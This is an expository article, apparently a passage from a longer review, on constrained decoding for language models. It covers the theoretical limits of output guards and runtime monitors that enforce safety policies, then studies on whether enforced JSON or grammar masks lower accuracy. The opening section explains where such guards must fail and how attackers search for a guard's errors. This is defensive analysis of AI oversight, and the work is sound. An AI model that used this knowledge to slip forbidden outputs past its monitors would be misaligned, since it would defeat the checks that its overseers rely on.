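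The policy "never output a program that deletes a file when someone runs it" is undecidable because a program can run any other program first and delete a file only if that program halts. Checking the policy would therefore require solving the halting problem, as would deciding whether a model's answer will contain a certain phone number. The policy becomes decidable if the model can write only programs that stop within a number of steps computable from their text, because the guard can then run each program to the end and check whether it deletes a file.

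This limit also applies to constrained decoding. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can list every safe program in a Turing-complete language. If a decoder wrote only safe programs and could produce all but finitely many of them, an algorithm could list them all by running the decoder on every prompt and seed and adding the missing programs by hand. A decoder that writes only safe programs must therefore leave out infinitely many of them, so the perfect solver in AGDecode's theorem cannot exist for such a language.

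A monitor that watches the program run has an easier task, because it can stop the program just before a deletion without predicting whether one will ever occur. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. If the rule is a list of harmful actions, the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. The authentication rule in Agent-C is almost as simple to check, by reading back through the earlier calls. The monitor must observe every action and be able to stop it.

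Monitoring doesn't help if the harm comes from the content of an otherwise ordinary action. Sending an email is the same action whether the attached program is safe or not. If the policy forbids sending dangerous programs, the monitor has to determine whether the attachment is dangerous before the email is sent, which is the same problem the guard has. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the program when it tries to delete a file.

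The theorem about guards does not set a minimum error rate in practice. A token budget limits a model to finitely many possible outputs, and every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists for each budget. If the policy is undecidable, though, no single algorithm can construct the guard for every budget.

Even when output length is unlimited, a guard's average error can be arbitrarily small. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the probability. A guard that stored the correct verdict for each text on this list and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Such a guard exists even if the policy is undecidable, although no general algorithm can then fill in the verdicts for every such list.

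A guard's low average error rate does not protect against attackers, who look for the outputs it gets wrong. Suppose one in a thousand requests comes from an attacker and one in a hundred of those attacks succeeds. A service that answers a billion requests would release about 10,000 forbidden outputs, even if its guard made no errors on the other requests.

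## Whether forcing a format lowers accuracy

Constrained decoding can guarantee a valid JSON object, but several experiments since 2024 have found that models answer less accurately when they have to use JSON. There are three possible causes:

- The prompt asks for a format, and this request changes what the model writes.
- The mask removes tokens, and this changes the probabilities of the texts that remain.
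- The format leaves the model no room to reason before it answers.

Comparing free text with enforced JSON can involve all three at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it.

### How masking distorts the distribution

Suppose a travel program accepts only two answers, "New Delhi" and "Mumbai". When a user asks for a destination, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Mumbai" 0.1. After "New", it gives "York" 0.99 and "Delhi" 0.01.

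The mask allows both first tokens, because "New" can still become "New Delhi". If the decoding rule picks "New", the mask removes "York" and leaves only "Delhi". Under random sampling, the program therefore receives "New Delhi" with probability 0.9, although the model assigned it a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

The natural target is the model's own distribution, restricted to the valid answers:

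p(x given that x is valid) = p(x) / (total probability of all valid texts)

The valid answers have a total probability of 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109. "New Delhi" should therefore get 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8 percent, and "Mumbai" the other 92 percent.

This formula divides every valid text's probability by the same number, but masking does not. Let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. A text x of n tokens then has the probability

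p_mask(x) = p(x) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

For "New Delhi", Z_1 is 1 and Z_2 is 0.01, so masking multiplies its probability by 100. For "Mumbai", the product of Z_1 and Z_2 is 1, so its probability stays at 0.1. Masking favors texts with a probable beginning, even if the model would almost never have finished them that way. Both answers satisfy the rule, so the distortion doesn't affect the soundness proof.

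### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to sample from the restricted distribution. Masking only requires checking whether a token has a valid continuation. Getting the probabilities right also requires calculating how likely the model is to produce one. The correct weight is the token's probability multiplied by that likelihood, which is 0.9 × 0.01 for "New" and 0.1 × 1 for "Mumbai". Calculating the likelihood generally requires a sum over all possible continuations, and *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls exact sampling intractable.

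Rejection sampling is a simple method that needs no such sum. It runs the model without a mask, discards any invalid text and tries again. Its results follow the correct distribution, but it needs about nine attempts on average in the example, and would need an average of a million for a rule that one output in a million satisfies.

Park and colleagues' own algorithm, ASAp, records each invalid text it draws and removes that text's probability from the distribution, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes it. After drawing "New York" once, ASAp subtracts 0.891 from the 0.9 for "New", which leaves 0.009, so the next draw has the correct probabilities. But a real grammar excludes far more than one text, and the number of invalid texts grows exponentially with length. When most outputs are invalid, ASAp takes about as much computation as rejection sampling.

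Another approach, importance sampling, keeps the mask and corrects for it afterward. It draws several texts under the mask and weights each one by its product Z_1 · … · Z_n. "New Delhi" gets a weight of 0.01 and "Mumbai" a weight of 1, which restores the correct ratio. But if the decoder draws ten texts, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are "New Delhi", which leaves no "Mumbai" to weight. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the texts are still incomplete, so it can drop low-weight candidates early and copy high-weight ones.

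These corrections multiply the computation needed to generate a text and don't always improve the result. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning, which needed only one greedy pass, with sampling methods that each drew ten texts. On a task called Gloss, the trained model scored about 0.55, plain greedy decoding 0.339 and sequential Monte Carlo 0.236.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a correction that takes less computation. The method uses 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to learn how to adjust the token probabilities based on the parser's state. The adjustment is approximate because two texts can leave the parser in the same state even though the model is much more likely to complete one correctly.

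### The experiment that started the dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks, with nine versions of each prompt. Another language model extracted the final answers, so that small formatting errors would not lower a model's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. "JSON requested" means that only the prompt asked for JSON, while "JSON mode" also used a setting that enforces it.

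| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Asking for the format, without enforcing it, lowered Llama's accuracy on Last Letter by 42 points. The collapse in JSON mode has a different explanation, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of its Last Letter responses in that mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before writing any reasoning. JSON mode enforced valid JSON but not the order of the fields.

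GPT-4o mini did better with a service that enforces a complete schema than with requested JSON. On GSM8K it scored 91.7 percent with the enforced schema, 87.2 with requested JSON, and 94.6 with free text. On Last Letter the enforced schema gave the best result, 86.1 percent compared with 83.1 for free text.

Requiring a format also improved accuracy on some classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diseases, its accuracy was 41.6 percent in free text, 60.3 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9 percent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format reduced errors by narrowing the possible answers.

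The company .txt, which makes dotjson, replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found several mistakes in the prompts. Two of the three descriptions of one task gave the number of choices as "four" but listed seven. Some of the worked examples for that task came from an unrelated dataset, and the wording of the format instructions changed from task to task. These mistakes make the exact numbers less reliable, but the wrong count probably affected free text and JSON alike, so it does little to explain the gap between them.

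### What a model cannot answer without reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that a strict enough grammar limits what any transformer can compute. If a grammar permits only finitely many outputs, their length is bounded, so the model gets at most a fixed number of forward passes. Like a single pass, a fixed number of passes can only solve problems in TC⁰.

If the grammar permits only 0 or 1, for example, the model must answer in one pass. Probably no transformer can decide in one pass whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes, although some transformer can with a chain of thought. Grammar-aligned decoding doesn't remove this limit, which comes from the length of the output rather than its probability.

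In theory, extending the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer solves this problem. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it restores the computing power of a chain of thought. Their impossibility proof doesn't cover a JSON object that begins with a reasoning field of unlimited length, because the grammar for such an object permits infinitely many outputs.

Their decoder, CRANE, alternates between free and constrained text. The prompt tells the model to put mathematical expressions between the markers << and >>, and the mask applies only there. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the nine models they tested on GSM-Symbolic, where the answer is a formula instead of a number. The first two columns come from runs without a chain-of-thought prompt.

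| Model | No mask | Mask | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Across the nine models, adding the mask to a direct answer changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points. The mask therefore lowered accuracy little, if at all, here, even though it also barred variables that the problem didn't mention. Reasoning raised accuracy for most models, and CRANE added another 2 to 10 points. Part of CRANE's gain came from repairing syntax, because 5 to 18 percent of the answers produced by unconstrained reasoning ended in an invalid expression.

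On FOLIO, where the model translates sentences into formal logic, the grammar allows reasoning in comments. Ordinary constrained decoding, which applies the mask throughout, beat free reasoning for all three models. Llama 3.1 8B got 32 percent right with free reasoning, 39 percent with ordinary constrained decoding, and 46 percent with CRANE.

### The request or the mask

Lee and colleagues tested separately how asking for a format and enforcing it with a mask affect accuracy. Six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in free text or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each format had a place for reasoning before the answer. The team then switched the mask on or off while keeping the prompt the same.

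| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested, no mask | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested, mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking the model for a format lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and enforcing the format with a token mask lowered it by less than 2. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already present without the mask.

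Requesting a format may lower accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning. Many of the models reasoned less even though they had room to reason, and the formatted output was shorter than the free-form output in 71 percent of cases. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made the output much shorter or much longer.

Some newer models avoid the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1 to 3 points on average when the prompt requested a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from special training, because the companies don't publish the details. They also tested only four commercial models, all among their makers' cheaper models.

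In one case, masking tokens to enforce an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, to 29.5 percent. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem and scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

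### A proof that masking does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that a mask cannot lower the probability of the correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, and the correct answer must satisfy the rule. If y is that answer, then

p_mask(y) = p(y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n) ≥ p(y)

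because no Z_t is larger than 1. The formula is the same one that describes the distortion, and the two results are compatible. If "Mumbai" is the right destination, the model chooses it with probability 0.1 without a mask and 0.1 with one. The mask does no harm, but it also misses most of the possible gain, since the correctly restricted distribution would give "Mumbai" 92 percent.

With greedy decoding, the mask does not change an output that would have been valid without it, because each token in that output is both allowed and the highest-scoring.

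In the proof, an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers even when the format was invalid, which helps explain why they found a small loss from masking where Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Strict scoring is more relevant when a program needs valid JSON, because it can't use an answer it can't parse, but lenient scoring makes more sense for a human reader.

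Nguyen and colleagues tested the prediction by having the model answer in three ways. It reasoned and answered inside one JSON object, reasoned freely and then added a JSON answer, or reasoned freely before a second model, Qwen3-32B, formatted the answer. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent, without and with the mask.

| Model | All in JSON | Reasoning, then JSON | Second model formats |
|---|---|---|---|
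| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 → 63.4 | 68.8 → 75.8 | 72.9 → 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 → 71.8 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 → 90.9 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 88.8 → 90.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 → 91.9 | 90.4 → 93.9 | 91.1 → 92.6 |

The largest gains in the first column come mostly from preventing invalid output. Without the mask, only 28.5 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's JSON answers were readable, and the scoring rejected even a correct JSON object if it was inside a Markdown code block. The choice of format matters even when the mask itself does no harm. With the mask on, reasoning in free text beat reasoning inside JSON by 12 points for the smallest model in the table and by less than 1 point for Qwen3-8B.

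These masks also restricted the answer itself, for example to non-negative integers. On Last Letter, they required exactly four letters. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the length enforced, it wrote "oyaa". When Llama 3 8B reasoned first and then answered in JSON, enforcing the format alone did not change its accuracy, but also enforcing the length raised it from 53.6 to 71.0 percent.

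In a separate test, the prompt asked Qwen3.5-4B whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative". When the mask allowed only these two words, the model scored 94.8 percent, about the same as without a mask. When the mask banned both and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell to 85.8 percent. The proof doesn't apply to the second case, because the mask excluded the answers the prompt asked for.

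### Small models and wrong answers in valid JSON

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each was given 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. With JSON requested in the prompt, 61.5 percent of outputs matched the schema and 19.7 percent of answers were correct. With a mask that left room only for the answer, every output matched the schema, but 11.0 percent of answers were correct.

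The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, so a program that can use only valid objects would get about as many correct answers as before. But valid objects with a wrong answer rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent of all outputs. A program can detect invalid JSON and try again, but a wrong answer in valid JSON passes that check.

The effect also depended on the model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the mask because it handled JSON poorly without one. Ray tested Qwen2.5-3B separately, and its accuracy fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent.

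In another experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All entries were valid JSON with or without the mask, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5 percent without it to 48.0 percent with it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, one request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

This result is puzzling because an exact mask should hardly affect a model whose outputs are already valid. If the prompt was the same, the engine must have excluded some texts that the schema permits. For example, it may have required a certain spacing or field order, which a JSON validator ignores. Ray doesn't identify the cause but reports that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two serving engines, so the loss may come from the implementation rather than from masking itself.

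### Reasoning first, formatting afterward

If the loss comes mainly from reasoning in a format, the obvious remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before applying the format. In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, does this within a single run. The model writes freely until it picks the end-of-sequence token. The decoder then turns on the mask instead of stopping, and the model writes its answer as JSON.

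Nguyen and colleagues also tried switching on the mask at the first opening brace, but models often write braces while they are still working. Adding this trigger cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4 to 61.9 percent. With the end token as the only trigger, In-Writing usually beat enforcing JSON from the start and added only 5 to 20 tokens in most tests.

CRANE also works within one run, but it applies its mask only after the model writes the opening marker. In-Writing scored far higher than CRANE on GSM-Symbolic for most models, but the comparison is unreliable because Nguyen and colleagues graded In-Writing's formulas by hand and accepted some that the original test would have rejected.

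Two-stage formatting asks for an ordinary answer in one call and converts it to the required format in a second. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. It also recovered much of the quality lost to formatting in essays and other writing. It uses roughly twice as many tokens, and the output is guaranteed to be valid only if the second call uses a mask.

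Reasoning models already work in a similar way. With their hidden chain of thought turned on, the average effect of a format on the three reasoning tasks ranged from −3 to +8 points, compared with −11 to +3 without it. Turning on the chain of thought was less dependable than two-stage formatting, with 43 significant improvements and 11 significant losses, and it did not help with writing.

Reddy and colleagues proposed draft-conditioned constrained decoding in 2026. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model first writes a draft without constraints, then generates the output under a mask with the draft in its context. This should also reduce the distortion. If the model has already chosen "Mumbai" in the draft, it will give "New" very little probability, and the mask will have almost nothing to correct.

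The final step can still introduce errors. In one GSM8K case, the model finished its reasoning with "$52,500", but In-Writing's answer field contained "52". Both were wrong, as the correct answer was 25,000. If the field allowed only digits, the mask would have removed the comma, and ending the number there may have been the most probable choice left, which would be the same distortion as in the travel example.

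Letting the model reason without the mask also narrows the guarantee, because the invariant holds only for the text the mask covers. That is enough when a program reads only the JSON. For a rule such as "never print this phone number", the mask has to cover everything the user can see, including any visible reasoning. Such a rule should lower accuracy only slightly, since it requires no special format and lets the model reason in almost any words.
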